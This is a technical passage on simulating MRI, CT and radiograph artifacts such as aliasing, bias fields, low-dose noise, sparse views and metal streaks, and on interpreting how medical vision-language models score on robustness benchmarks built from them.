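For $R=2$ and 256 lines, the picture consists of two equally bright copies, 128 pixels apart. Aliasing is thus the extreme case of ghosting, in which the copy is as bright as the original. TorchIO's *Augmentation* page lists no transform for aliasing, but a tester can simulate it with a short script that sets the unwanted lines of a Fourier transform to zero.

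Two clinical situations lead to this formula. Xu and colleagues describe a field of view too small for the anatomy. Only the parts outside the field fold over, so the nose may appear over the back of the head while most of the brain stays clear. Liu and colleagues describe accelerated scanning, in which the scanner skips lines to save time. Modern scanners separate the resulting overlapping copies by comparing the signals from several receiver coils. When this works, the final image has more noise and perhaps a faint leftover fold. Two full-strength copies of a brain are therefore a much harsher test than a typical accelerated scan.

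### Bias fields

A receiver coil picks up nearby tissue more strongly than distant tissue, and the radio pulse doesn't reach all tissue evenly. Both effects make brightness vary smoothly across the picture. The usual model is a multiplication,

$$I'(\mathbf r)=b(\mathbf r)\,I(\mathbf r),$$

with a slowly varying function $b$. `RandomBiasField` uses the exponential of a polynomial for $b$, which keeps it positive. The parameter `order` is the degree of the polynomial, and `coefficients` limits the size of its random coefficients. In three dimensions a third-order polynomial has 20 terms. If each coefficient lies between −0.25 and 0.25, a typical change in brightness is about 15% at the center of the volume and a factor of 1.9 at its corners, which the head doesn't reach.

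A bias field can be simulated without k-space data, so it is the easiest of the four artifacts to apply to a finished image. In a real scan, the coil receives less signal from distant tissue but no less noise, so dark regions are also grainy. Multiplying a finished image by a bias field dims the noise along with the tissue, which makes the test too easy for the model. Multiplication also doesn't reproduce the effect of an uneven radio pulse, which can change the contrast between two tissues as well as their brightness.

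### "Banding" and other ambiguous names

Xu and colleagues use "banding" for regular stripes caused by radio-frequency interference. `RandomSpike` imitates them by corrupting single points in k-space, the same error as in the heart scan by Moratal and colleagues. Its parameters set the number and intensity of the spikes. But the paper that Xu and colleagues cite for banding is about a different artifact, the bands that neural networks produce when they reconstruct accelerated scans. MRI physicists also use the word for dark bands in balanced steady-state free precession, a fast technique common in heart imaging. Those bands appear where small errors in the magnetic field make the signal cancel. A model that handles the stripes well may still fail on either of the other two kinds of banding.

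Liu and colleagues' definition of ghosting in MedQ-Deg, as periodic, motion-induced Gibbs ringing, has a similar problem. Gibbs ringing normally means the ripples that appear beside sharp edges when a scan leaves out the outer part of k-space, and it occurs even when the patient lies perfectly still. Comparing two tests by their code is therefore safer than comparing them by the names of their artifacts.

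### A starting point for the settings

*Identity-Duplication Auditing in National-Scale Neuroimaging Repositories* (2026) gives one set of mild settings for TorchIO artifacts. The artifacts were added to some of the images used to train a network to recognize brain scans of the same person. The settings are mild because the person had to remain recognizable.

| Artifact | Function | Main parameters | Mild settings |
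|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | `RandomMotion` | `degrees`, `translation`, `num_transforms` | 0 to 4°, 0 to 2 mm, 1 movement |
| Ghosting | `RandomGhosting` | `num_ghosts`, `axes`, `intensity` | 2 or 3 ghosts, intensity 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Bias field | `RandomBiasField` | `coefficients`, `order` | 0.25, order 3 |
| Stripes | `RandomSpike` | `num_spikes`, `intensity` | None given |

The formula above gives these ghosts between 7% and 33% of the original's brightness. This range is reasonable for a pilot at the weak level, but a setting that preserves a person's identity can still hide a small lesion, so a radiologist should review the results before anyone labels them weak.

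### What a finished slice cannot reproduce

A finished 2D picture has no phase, no separate coil signals and no neighboring slices, and each loss affects the artifacts differently.

The missing phase matters most for ghosting and aliasing. In a real scan, the overlapping copies have different phases, so they reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. Copies made from a magnitude image all start with the same phase, so in simulated aliasing they add up everywhere.

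Without separate data from each coil, a tester can fold an image but not unfold it. The tester therefore can't reproduce the artifacts left by a failed unfolding, which hospitals are more likely to see than a complete fold.

When a patient nods during a scan, a small tumor may move out of the slice and be missing from some of the k-space lines. A simulation based on a single slice can only model in-plane motion, which smears the tumor but never removes it.

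Picture files usually don't record the slow direction either, so the tester has to choose it. In a horizontal slice through the head, ghosts of moving eyes run back across the brain if the slow direction is front to back, but mostly miss the brain if it is left to right. Simulating ghosts in both directions on a few dozen images would show whether the choice affects the score.

### Aliasing brings five models down to about the same level

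RobustMed-Bench has the most detailed MRI results for question answering. The main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 77.05% of closed questions correctly on clean images. It lost 6.56 points under motion, 22.95 under aliasing and 1.64 under banding. The table gives the scores of four models, with the drop in parentheses. Closed questions use accuracy and open questions use ROUGE-1, the single-word form of ROUGE. (In one passage Xu and colleagues swap the words "open-ended" and "closed-ended", but their choice of metrics settles which is which.)

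| Model | Questions | Clean | Motion | Aliasing | Banding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Closed | 77.05 | 70.49 (6.56) | 54.10 (22.95) | 75.41 (1.64) |
| | Open | 45.95 | 39.51 (6.44) | 18.36 (27.59) | 43.86 (2.09) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 74.59 | 70.49 (4.10) | 59.02 (15.57) | 74.59 (0.00) |
| | Open | 38.89 | 28.17 (10.72) | 23.64 (15.25) | 35.50 (3.39) |
| InternVL3-9B | Closed | 77.05 | 71.31 (5.74) | 59.84 (17.21) | 74.59 (2.46) |
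| | Open | 43.09 | 38.21 (4.88) | 31.62 (11.47) | 42.34 (0.75) |
| Lingshu-7B | Closed | 91.80 | 84.43 (7.37) | 56.56 (35.24) | 88.52 (3.28) |
| | Open | 86.47 | 82.02 (4.45) | 63.93 (22.54) | 83.40 (3.07) |

A fifth model, GPT-5-mini, lost about 26 points on closed questions under aliasing and 7 under banding. The four models in the table each lost 4 to 7 points on closed questions under motion, or a handful of questions per model.

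All five models score between 54% and 60% on the aliased images, although their clean accuracies range from 75% to 92%. If most of the closed questions are yes-or-no questions, this is only slightly better than guessing. Most likely, the aliased images gave the models almost no useful information, and each model's accuracy fell to roughly what it could get from the question alone. Lingshu's accuracy fell the most, more than twice as much as GPT-4o-mini's, because it started highest, helped by training on SLAKE data. The drops therefore can't be used to rank the models by robustness.

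Lingshu's open answers fit the same explanation. They still score 63.93 on folded images, well above any other model's score on clean ones. Part of this lead may come from style, since training on SLAKE teaches a model how short the expected answers are, which raises its ROUGE score. Lingshu may also have learned which answers usually go with which questions. Running it without the images would show how much of its score depends on them.

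Xu and colleagues say aliasing has a large effect because it destroys the overall structure of the image, while the other artifacts affect details and resolution. This is plausible and fits the formula, in which the second copy of the image is as bright as the first. Even with their feature correction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's closed accuracy on aliased images rose only to 60.26%. But they did not match the artifacts in strength, and stronger banding could have done more damage than weaker aliasing, so the order of aliasing, motion and banding holds only for their settings. They also report no check by radiologists on whether the aliased images were still readable. If the images were unreadable, the drop in accuracy doesn't show a weakness in the models.

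The order did hold on a second set of questions, the multiple-choice ones from OmniMedVQA. Qwen2.5-VL-7B started at 73.62% accuracy and lost 4.91 points under motion, 24.85 under aliasing and 4.29 under banding. It still got 48.77% right on the aliased images, about twice the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Either those images kept some usable information or many of the questions are easy to guess from their wording.

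### MedQ-Deg and MedFM-Robust

MedQ-Deg has 1,960 degraded pairs with MRI artifacts: 936 with a bias field, 672 with undersampling and 352 with ghosting. Liu and colleagues show each artifact's effect only as colors in a heatmap. Their numerical results group the MRI artifacts with those of CT and tissue slides. Of the five groups, this one had the largest average drop, 5.4 points, compared with 2.0 for changes in brightness and contrast. They conclude that models are strikingly vulnerable to artifacts that follow from the physics of the scanner.

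The evidence for MRI is limited. Only 37% of the pairs in the group are MRI, and nearly half of those have a bias field, a change in brightness that varies across the picture. Undersampling could be causing a large drop while the bias field causes almost none, or CT could account for most of the effect. The 4.6-point drop in the separate "motion" group doesn't show how a patient's movement during a scan affects a model's accuracy, because that group consists of rotations and shifts of the finished picture, with no mixing of k-space lines.

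Cui and colleagues simulated bias fields and ghosting, but they pooled their question-answering scores across eight types of image. They reported separate MRI results for segmentation, in which a network outlines a tumor. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. Brain MRI was the most stable of their datasets, with an average IoU drop of 0.019. They tested 11 combinations of network and training method, using two networks, and MRI artifacts lowered IoU less than generic corruptions such as noise and blur in 10 of them. For example, a fully retrained MedSAM had an IoU of 0.878 on clean images, which fell by 0.011 under MRI artifacts and by 0.022 under generic corruptions.

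This MRI result conflicts with Cui and colleagues' overall finding that artifacts specific to an image type are the most damaging. Nine of their 15 worst corruptions were of that kind, and the most damaging were motion in retinal scans and light reflections in endoscopy. The MRI result is weak evidence about VLMs, because outlining a tumor is a different task from naming it. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a realistic MRI artifact necessarily reduces a model's performance more than a generic one.

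### When a weak artifact raises accuracy

Cheng and colleagues asked models whether brain scans showed a tumor. Accuracy averaged 64.5% on the original images and fell by a relative 3.34%, or about 2 percentage points, under weak artifacts. However, a weak bias field raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9%, and weak cropping raised the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 13.3%, from about 65% to 73.9%.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's accuracy rose on images with a bias field because the model refused fewer questions. A bias field is unlikely to make tumors easier to see. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so the measured accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those answers. For example, a model that answers 80% of the questions on clean images and gets 80% of those right scores 64%. If it answers 90% on degraded images and gets 78% of those right, it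 scores 70%, although its answers have become less reliable. A tester can detect this by reporting the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those answers separately.

BiomedCLIP never refuses to answer, yet its accuracy also rose, from 77.0% to 80.1% under weak noise. Its sensitivity was 78.2% on those noisy images, while Cheng and colleagues report 95.0% on the original ones. The test set has equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If both sensitivities come from the same prompt, specificity must have risen from 59% to 82%. In that case, the noise made the model less likely to report a tumor, which removed 23 false alarms among the 100 healthy scans but added 17 missed tumors among the 100 diseased ones.

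The improvement from cropping may well be real, because removing the empty background makes the brain larger and more detailed in a model that resizes every image to a fixed number of pixels. In that case, the gain reflects a flaw in how the clean images were prepared. But the dataset also merges three collections, so a model could use the width of the black margin as a clue to the diagnosis, as it could use body size in the COVID-19 X-rays, and cropping would change that clue. Cropping all images to the head before the test would deal with both problems.

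Some of the gain may also be luck. Claude's improvement on 200 images is a net change of about 17 answers. Cheng and colleagues tested five artifacts on several models with three kinds of prompt, and the largest gain among so many results probably overstates the true effect. Repeating the comparison on new images would show how much of the gain is real.

### Whether the models notice strong artifacts

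In Cheng and colleagues' test, the models flagged poor quality in an average of only 19.4% of the brain scans with strong artifacts. GPT-4o flagged 23% of the scans with strong motion, far fewer than either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The older version of Claude flagged 94.5% of the scans with strong noise but none of those with strong rotation.

A model that answers without flagging rotation may be responding correctly, since a radiologist can turn a rotated image upright and read it. Counting rotation among the artifacts a model should report therefore lowers the average flagging rate unfairly. The low flagging rate for motion is a real weakness, because mixed k-space lines can permanently hide a tumor.

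The prompt also had a large effect. The newer Claude flagged 62.9% of scans with strong noise when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt required a category such as "diseased" or "normal". Many automated systems require a category because software can process such answers easily. Adding "unreadable" to the permitted categories would be easy, and a test should include it if the hospital's system will.

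## CT: low-dose noise, missing views and metal streaks

CT artifacts start in the sinogram, as MRI artifacts start in k-space. To simulate a CT artifact, the tester projects a slice into a sinogram, alters the sinogram and reconstructs the slice from it.

### How many photons get through

If the X-ray tube sends $I_0$ photons along a ray, the average number that reach the detector is

$$I=I_0\,e^{-p},\qquad p=\int \mu\,dl,$$

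where $\mu$ is the attenuation at each point on the path. The line integral $p$ is the value that goes into the sinogram. *Physics-/Model-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2022) names two main sources of noise in this measurement: chance variation in the number of photons, and electronic noise from the detector.

Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, so a count that averages $I$ typically varies by $\sqrt I$, a relative error of $1/\sqrt I$. The scanner takes the logarithm of the count, which turns a small relative error in $I$ into an absolute error of the same size in $p$:

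$$\sigma_p\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt I}=\frac{e^{p/2}}{\sqrt{I_0}}.$$

The noise therefore grows exponentially with the line integral. Suppose the tube sends 100,000 photons along a ray with a line integral of 4, about what 20 cm of water would give. About 1,830 photons arrive, and the noise is 0.023. At a quarter of the dose, about 460 arrive, and the noise doubles to 0.047. A ray that runs sideways through both hips might have a line integral of 7. At the full dose, only 91 photons arrive, and the noise is 0.105.

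Electronic noise adds the same amount to every reading, so it matters most where few photons arrive. If it is equivalent to 10 photons, it raises the total noise by about 3% on the first ray and by 45% on the ray through the hips.

### Why noise on the finished slice looks different

Back-projection smears the error in each ray's measurement along the whole ray. In a round part of the body, rays from all directions are about equally noisy, and their smears cross to form grain. In the pelvis or shoulders, the sideways rays are much noisier than the front-to-back ones, so their smears stand out as horizontal streaks.

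Gaussian noise added to a finished slice gives every pixel an independent error of the same typical size, whether the pixel shows air or the middle of the pelvis. In a real scan, the noise is usually strongest deep in the body, and errors in nearby pixels are correlated because some of the same rays pass through them. Resizing the slice for a model weakens the two kinds of noise by different amounts, so noise levels that match on the original slice may not match in the model's input.

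Noise added to the sinogram should vary by ray, because rays that pass through dense material are noisier. One setting in *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography* (2026) instead gives every ray the same level of Gaussian noise, at 1%, 3% or 5% of the sinogram's standard deviation. This imitates electronic noise and gives the grain a CT-like texture, but it leaves out the extra noise on the denser paths.

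### Simulating a lower dose

Taifour, Tliba and colleagues (2026), in *CT-DegradBench*, start from a slice in HU and convert each value $x$ to attenuation with $\mu=\mu_{\text{water}}(1+x/1000)$. They project the slice to get a clean sinogram $s$, then draw photon counts $K$ and compute a noisy one:

$$K\sim\text{Poisson}(\alpha I_0e^{-s}),\qquad s_{\text{noisy}}=-\log\frac{K+e+\delta}{\alpha I_0}.$$

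Here $\alpha$ sets the dose, $e$ is Gaussian electronic noise, and $\delta$ is a small number that stabilizes the logarithm. Filtered back-projection then produces the degraded slice. *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics* (2026) includes a similar method for scans with lung nodules.

It is easy to get the units wrong because projection software often only adds up pixel values, and the tester has to multiply the sum by the pixel width. If water has an attenuation of 0.19 per cm and pixels are 0.7 mm wide, a 300-pixel path through water has a line integral of 4. Without the pixel width, the result is 57, and practically no photons would reach the detector.

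The original slice already contains noise. A quarter-dose scan has four times the noise variance of a full-dose one, so the tester needs to add only three times the original variance. Adding four times would bring the total to five times, which corresponds to a fifth of the dose.

*Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics* (2026) simulates low-dose noise using pairs of images. Subtracting a full-dose image from its 10%-dose version leaves only noise, with about nine times the variance of the full-dose noise. For a target dose $D$, expressed as a fraction of the full dose, the tester multiplies this noise image by $\sqrt{(1/D-1)/9}$ and adds it to the full-dose image. For a quarter of the full dose, the factor is 0.58. The method keeps a realistic noise texture but needs the paired image, and it probably underestimates electronic noise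 at very low doses.

Dose percentages are hard to compare between simulations. *Quantitative analysis of image quality in low-dose CT imaging for Covid-19 patients* (2021) uses 10,000 photons per detector element as the full dose and 1,000 as a 10% dose. In *Stability and Robustness Analysis of Regularized Reconstruction Methods for Low-Dose Computed Tomography*, 10,000 photons is the most severe of the settings that have only photon noise. A test report should therefore give both the photon count and the noise in HU, measured in a uniform organ such as the liver.

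Taifour and colleagues instead control severity by multiplying the noise in the sinogram by 1, 2, 2.5 or 4. Doubling it matches the photon noise at a quarter of the dose, but only doubles the electronic noise, which would quadruple in a real quarter-dose scan.

### Missing views

Filtering gives each projection negative values beside every dense structure. These values cancel the smears from other angles only when there are enough views. With too few, straight streaks radiate from bone and other sharp edges.

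With $N$ views spread evenly over half a turn, neighboring smears are $\pi r/N$ apart at a distance $r$ from the structure. They begin to separate once this gap exceeds the pixel width $w$, at about

$$r=\frac{Nw}{\pi}.$$

For 0.7 mm pixels, that distance is 160 mm with 720 views but only 13 mm with 60. At 60 views, streaks from the spine and ribs can reach most of the abdomen.

To simulate missing views, the tester keeps only some of the angles. Taifour and colleagues use 180, 90, 60 or 45 views, and Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) keep 120, 60 or 30 out of 720 in *AgentCT*. If a script sets the missing views to zero instead of leaving them out, the tester has to scale the result up, by a factor of 12 for 60 views out of 720. Otherwise the whole body comes out nearly as dark as air.

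Liu and colleagues also simulate limited-angle scans, which are missing a continuous part of the angular range rather than views spread throughout it. An edge appears sharp only if some measured ray runs along it, so a limited-angle scan can blur one side of a lesion and leave the other side clear. Liu and colleagues describe the sparse-view artifact as rings, although skipping views produces streaks.

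Xu and colleagues call low-dose and sparse-view artifacts extremely common in practice, which is fair only for low dose. Hospitals usually lower the dose by reducing the tube current, and scans with as few as 60 views are still mostly a research technique. A large performance drop under sparse views should therefore worry most hospitals less than an equal drop at low dose.

### How metal causes streaks

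An X-ray beam contains photons of many energies, and metal absorbs more of the low-energy ones, leaving a more penetrating beam. This effect is called beam hardening. Suppose a metal's attenuation is 4 per cm for half the photons and 1 per cm for the other half. One centimeter of the metal then gives a measured line integral of 1.64. Reconstruction models the line integral as proportional to thickness, so two centimeters should give 3.29, but the measured value is 2.69.

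A ray through two implants therefore gives too low a reading, and a dark band appears between them. *Complex Wavelet-Based Sinogram Segmentation for Metal Artifact Reduction in Cone-Beam CT* (2026) lists such bands among the typical signs of metal, along with bright and dark streaks around it. A single round implant is an exception because its projections are still consistent with each other, according to *CT sinogram-consistency learning for metal-induced beam hardening correction* (2017). The artifact is instead cupping, a false change in brightness from the edge of the implant to its center. A test image with one round pin may therefore be correct even if it shows hardly any streaks.

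Metal can also block nearly all the photons on a ray, which is called photon starvation. If 100,000 photons are sent along a ray with a line integral of 9, only about 12 reach the detector, and the noise in the measured line integral is 0.28. *Characterization of Metal Artifacts in X-ray Computed Tomography* (2014) explains that these streaks are most prominent along lines through several dense objects or a single very dense one. Scatter also adds errors.

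### Simulating metal or painting it

A realistic simulation has to include the range of photon energies. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (2024) notes that common noise models assume a single energy, so they cannot reproduce beam hardening.

*Automated Segmentation of Hip and Thigh Muscles in Metal Artifact-Contaminated CT* (2019) describes a fuller method. It took the shapes of real implants from scans made after hip surgery by selecting everything above 2,000 HU. These shapes were placed by hand in the hip joints of 20 scans from before surgery, and the result was projected with a full X-ray spectrum and given Poisson noise. Before reconstruction, the simulation applied the correction for beam hardening in water that is built into ordinary scanners. Without it, the images would also show hardening from soft tissue, which a clinical scanner largely removes.

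Chen and colleagues follow a similar procedure with titanium, iron and gold. They send 20 million photons along each ray, 200 times as many as in the example above, so photon starvation is mild except behind very dense metal.

Taifour and colleagues insert a region with the attenuation of metal, project the slice and reconstruct it. They report artifacts like those around real implants, but their equations for this step include neither a range of photon energies nor photon noise. Without these, the projections are correct for a slice containing metal, so back-projection should return that slice with a bright patch and at most faint streaks. Their combination of metal and noise is closer to a real scan because it can produce photon starvation.

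Painting bright and dark streaks on the finished image is quicker, but their position doesn't depend on the anatomy. Real streaks tend to follow the lines between dense objects, including bone. Semi-transparent painted streaks also leave the tissue detail underneath intact, while photon starvation destroys some of the measurements needed to reconstruct it. A compromise is to add false values to part of the sinogram, as Taifour and colleagues do for their separate streak artifact. This gives the streaks a realistic shape but doesn't connect them to an implant.

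### A starting point for the settings

Chen and colleagues applied all three artifacts to abdominal scans from the Mayo Clinic and compared the results with the clean slices. The table gives SSIM (a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images) and the typical error in HU, converted from the signal-to-noise ratios they report.

| Artifact | Setting | SSIM | Typical error (HU) |
|---|---|---|---|
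| Low dose | 1/2 | 0.778 | 48 |
| | 1/4 | 0.651 | 66 |
| | 1/10 | 0.441 | 108 |
| Sparse views | 120 | 0.855 | 40 |
| | 60 | 0.635 | 87 |
| | 30 | 0.468 | 159 |
| Metal | Titanium | 0.982 | 53 |
| | Iron | 0.924 | 97 |
| | Gold | 0.376 | 303 |

The low-dose settings are probably too noisy for their labels. The errors at a quarter and a tenth of the dose are 1.4 and 2.2 times the error at half dose. Adding all the noise of each reduced dose to the original scan would give these factors, while adding only the noise that the scan lacks would give 1.7 and 3.0. Titanium and iron are the sensible choices for metal artifacts, since a large gold implant in the abdomen is clinically unrealistic.

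### Starting from an 8-bit picture

An 8-bit image spreads its 256 gray levels over a single brightness window. For an abdominal window from −160 to 240 HU, each gray level covers about 1.6 HU, so rounding does little harm. The damage comes from clipping, which turns everything below −160 HU black and everything above 240 HU white.

Clipping at the upper end removes bone and metal values, which makes noise and streaks too weak, as explained earlier. Clipping at the lower end raises everything below −160 HU to −160 HU, which corresponds to 84% of the attenuation of water. In the simulation, 15 cm of air beside the patient would then absorb about nine-tenths of the photons. Lung tissue at −850 HU would appear more than five times as dense as it is, and the noise on a ray through 20 cm of lung would be nearly four times too strong.

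A tester with only such pictures can set the background outside the body to −1,000 HU before projecting, and avoid chest slices. The missing bone and metal values cannot be recovered. If the file doesn't record the window, even the conversion from gray levels to HU is a guess.

### Sparse views cost two open models more than ten points

In RobustMed-Bench, the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 73.48% of closed CT questions correctly on clean images. Its accuracy fell by 13.63 points with sparse views and 7.57 points at low dose. These percentages are consistent with a set of 132 questions, which would mean 18 and 10 fewer correct answers.

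Xu and colleagues tested the other four models on what appears to be a larger set of 280 closed questions. The table gives accuracy for closed questions and ROUGE-1 for open ones, with the drop in parentheses.

| Model | Questions | Clean | Sparse views | Low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 79.64 | 78.21 (1.43) | 79.29 (0.35) |
| | Open | 49.23 | 42.78 (6.45) | 48.72 (0.51) |
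| Lingshu-7B | Closed | 78.57 | 77.14 (1.43) | 75.71 (2.86) |
| | Open | 75.10 | 59.78 (15.32) | 70.56 (4.54) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 70.71 | 65.71 (5.00) | 67.86 (2.85) |
| | Open | 34.78 | 29.11 (5.67) | 27.91 (6.87) |
| InternVL3-9B | Closed | 78.57 | 67.86 (10.71) | 71.43 (7.14) |
| | Open | 37.68 | 24.90 (12.78) | 36.65 (1.03) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Closed | 73.48 | 59.85 (13.63) | 65.91 (7.57) |
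| | Open | 46.07 | 33.70 (12.37) | 36.53 (9.54) |

On the larger set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 13.22 points under sparse views, almost the same as on the smaller set. The paper has a second, slightly different result for InternVL3-9B, a fall from 75.71% to 64.29%.

The smallest drops could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini's drop of 1.43 points is four answers out of 280. If an artifact flipped 28 answers at random, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, the net change would typically be about five. InternVL3-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each lost 30 or more answers, which is too many to explain this way.

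These drops are better evidence of a weakness in the models than the ones under MRI aliasing, where all five models fell to about the same level. GPT-5-mini still answered 78% of the questions correctly on images that brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B down to 61%, so the images probably still contained the information needed to answer. GPT-5-mini may instead be better at guessing from the text, which could be checked by running the models without images. Lingshu-7B's small drop on closed questions is harder to interpret because the model was trained on SLAKE.

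Sparse views did more damage than low dose in most rows of the table. One exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, where its score of 54.68% fell by 11.58 points at low dose but only 6.90 with sparse views. Xu and colleagues state neither the dose nor the number of views, so readers can't tell whether the questions or the strength of the artifacts caused the reversal. For the same reason, a hospital can't use these numbers to predict how halving its own dose would affect a model's score.

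### The missed liver lesion

In the MedQ-Deg example at the start, a model missed a liver lesion under sparse views, which shows what such a drop can mean for a patient. Liver lesions are likely to be missed this way because they often differ from the surrounding tissue by only a few tens of HU, while the typical error at 60 views in the simulation by Chen and colleagues was 87 HU over the whole slice. A radiologist can often still see such a lesion because the streaks are straight and the lesion is not, but a model trained on few images with streaks may not distinguish the two.

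The missed lesion is a single example chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models miss lesions this way. MedQ-Deg has 1,440 degraded pairs with sparse views, 1,440 with a limited angle and 1,116 at low dose. As with MRI, Liu and colleagues give no separate numbers for these artifacts. Their numerical score for noise can't replace them, because 71% of the pairs behind it have ordinary Gaussian noise. A test for missed lesions should use low-contrast lesions and report sensitivity, because overall accuracy also counts questions about which organ the image shows.

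### Almost no results for metal

None of the five test sets gives a VLM's accuracy on CT metal streaks alone. MedFM-Robust, the only one that includes metal, also simulates cupping from beam hardening, but Cui and colleagues report no separate question-answering score for either artifact. Their segmentation results don't help because the segmentation datasets contain no CT.

Two works from 2026 offer indirect evidence. In one, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, to tell clean slices from ones with low-dose noise, sparse views or metal. It correctly classified 95.7% of 2,000 test images from new patients, and most errors were confusions between mild low-dose noise and clean slices. So a VLM can learn to recognize simulated metal artifacts, at least from the simulator it trained on. The model answered no clinical questions, so the result doesn't show whether it can read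 the tissue beneath a streak.

Emirdagi, Kurt and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Image Editing Foundation Models for Data-Efficient CT Metal Artifact Reduction*, found that general image-editing models with no adaptation to CT misinterpreted metal streaks as objects such as waffles or petri dishes. This suggests that general-purpose VLMs may also have trouble with metal streaks, although the models tested edit images rather than make diagnoses.

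A hospital that scans many patients with hip or spine implants would have to run the test itself. It should prepare three versions of each slice: the original, one with an implant added but no streaks, and one with both the implant and streaks. Comparing the first two shows whether the implant alone changes the model's answer, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the streaks. The hospital should also record whether a streak crosses the lesion, because an average over all slices could hide a large drop in performance on the few slices where this happens.

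## Radiographs: exposure, rotation and movement

A radiograph needs no reconstruction, so an error at one point on the detector mostly stays at that point. Radiograph artifacts therefore look easier to simulate than those of MRI and CT, and testers have usually altered the finished image. The obvious alteration gives the wrong result for two common faults, underexposure and a patient who stands at an angle.

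### Underexposure makes the picture grainy

On film, too little radiation gave a pale picture, but a digital system adjusts brightness and contrast automatically after each exposure. Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and colleagues (2022) explain in *From the use of exposure index in quality control testing* that, as a result, the amount of radiation no longer affects how dark the picture is but still affects the noise. An underexposed digital chest X-ray usually has normal brightness and too much noise, especially behind the heart and diaphragm, where few photons get through. Changing the brightness or gamma shifts the gray levels without adding noise, so it doesn't reproduce this fault.

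Radiographers monitor exposure with the exposure index, which is 100 times the radiation dose at the detector in micrograys, for a standard beam. The deviation index compares it with the target for the examination:

$$\mathrm{DI}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{actual exposure index}}{\text{target exposure index}}.$$

Half the target exposure gives a deviation index of −3.0, a quarter gives −6.0 and double gives +3.0. In *Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters*, Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and Kharita (2026) describe values within ±2 as good and within ±3 as acceptable, so half the target exposure is a mild fault.

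The deviation index depends on a target that each site sets, a weakness that *Bridging TG‑116 and TG‑232* also points out. In a survey published in 2018 and cited by Tsalafoutas and colleagues (2022), targets for adult abdominal X-rays ranged from 149 to 890, so the same image could have deviation indices almost 8 apart at two hospitals. A test report should therefore give the simulated photon count or detector dose along with the index.

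### Simulating a lower exposure

Let $g$ be the gray level of a pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. White areas received the fewest photons. If $N_0$ is the photon count in a black area and $c$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the counts in black and white areas, a pixel received about $N_0e^{-cg}$ photons. For a fraction $f$ of the original exposure, the tester draws a new count $K$ and converts it back to a gray level:

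$$K\sim\text{Poisson}(fN_0e^{-cg})+e,\qquad g'=-\frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{K}{fN_0},$$

where $e$ is Gaussian electronic noise. Dividing by $fN_0$ imitates the automatic adjustment and keeps the average brightness about the same. The program has to replace counts of zero or less with a small positive number before taking the logarithm.

As in CT, the original radiograph already contains photon noise. Halving the exposure should double the noise variance, but drawing new counts at $f=0.5$ triples it. Using $f/(1-f)$ instead of $f$ adds only the missing noise. This value is 1 for half exposure and one third for quarter exposure.

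*Denoise X* (2026) uses a simpler method to train a noise-removal network, applying a Poisson–Gaussian noise model to chest X-rays scaled between 0 and 1. One parameter sets the number of photons and another sets the electronic noise. If the Poisson noise acts directly on the gray levels, white areas get more noise than black ones, as they should in a chest X-ray. But the amount of noise then depends on the displayed gray level, not the photon count. Inverting the image first, so that dense tissue is dark, would put the most noise in the lungs, where there should be the least.

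Neither method can undo the sharpening and contrast processing in a finished picture, so $c$ is a guess. If the hospital can export images from before that processing, the tester should use those.

The order of adding noise and shrinking the image matters even more than the formula. The standard beam delivers roughly 30,000 photons per square millimeter for each microgray. At 2.5 micrograys, a common target for automatic exposure control, a detector pixel 0.14 mm wide receives about 1,500 photons, which gives 2.6% noise. Half the exposure gives 3.7%. These ideal figures leave out detector losses and blur. Shrinking a 43 cm wide image to 896 × 896 pixels, the input size of MedGemma, by averaging neighboring pixels reduces the noise at half exposure to about 1.1%. Shrinking it to 224 × 224, the input size of BiomedCLIP, reduces the noise to less than 0.3%.

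Testers should add noise to the full-size image, because adding 3.7% noise after shrinking the image to 224 pixels makes the noise nearly 14 times too strong. With noise added at full size, this test may well show that mild underexposure hardly affects a model.

### In-plane rotation and patient rotation

In-plane rotation turns the finished image, so all organs keep their positions relative to each other. This rotation simulates a tilted detector or a patient who leans sideways.

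Patient rotation happens when the patient turns one shoulder toward the detector. Let $x$ be the position of a structure across the body and $z$ its depth along the beam. After the patient turns by an angle $\theta$, the structure appears at about

$$x'=x\cos\theta+z\sin\theta.$$

Two structures at the same $x$ but 15 cm apart in depth overlap in an unrotated image. They appear 1.3 cm apart after a 5° turn and 2.6 cm apart after a 10° turn. Radiologists also use this shift to recognize rotation, because the inner ends of the collarbones, at the front of the chest, are no longer at equal distances from the spine at the back.

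Small changes in measured width can change a diagnosis. The cardiothoracic ratio is the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* gives a normal range of 0.42 to 0.50, and a higher value may indicate an enlarged heart. A heart 13.5 cm wide in a chest 28 cm wide has a ratio of 0.48, and widening the heart by half a centimeter would raise the ratio to 0.50. In-plane rotation leaves the ratio unchanged if the reader measures across the body. Patient rotation changes the outlines of the heart and chest, and can also make the mediastinum (the area between the lungs) look too wide by moving blood vessels out from in front of the spine.

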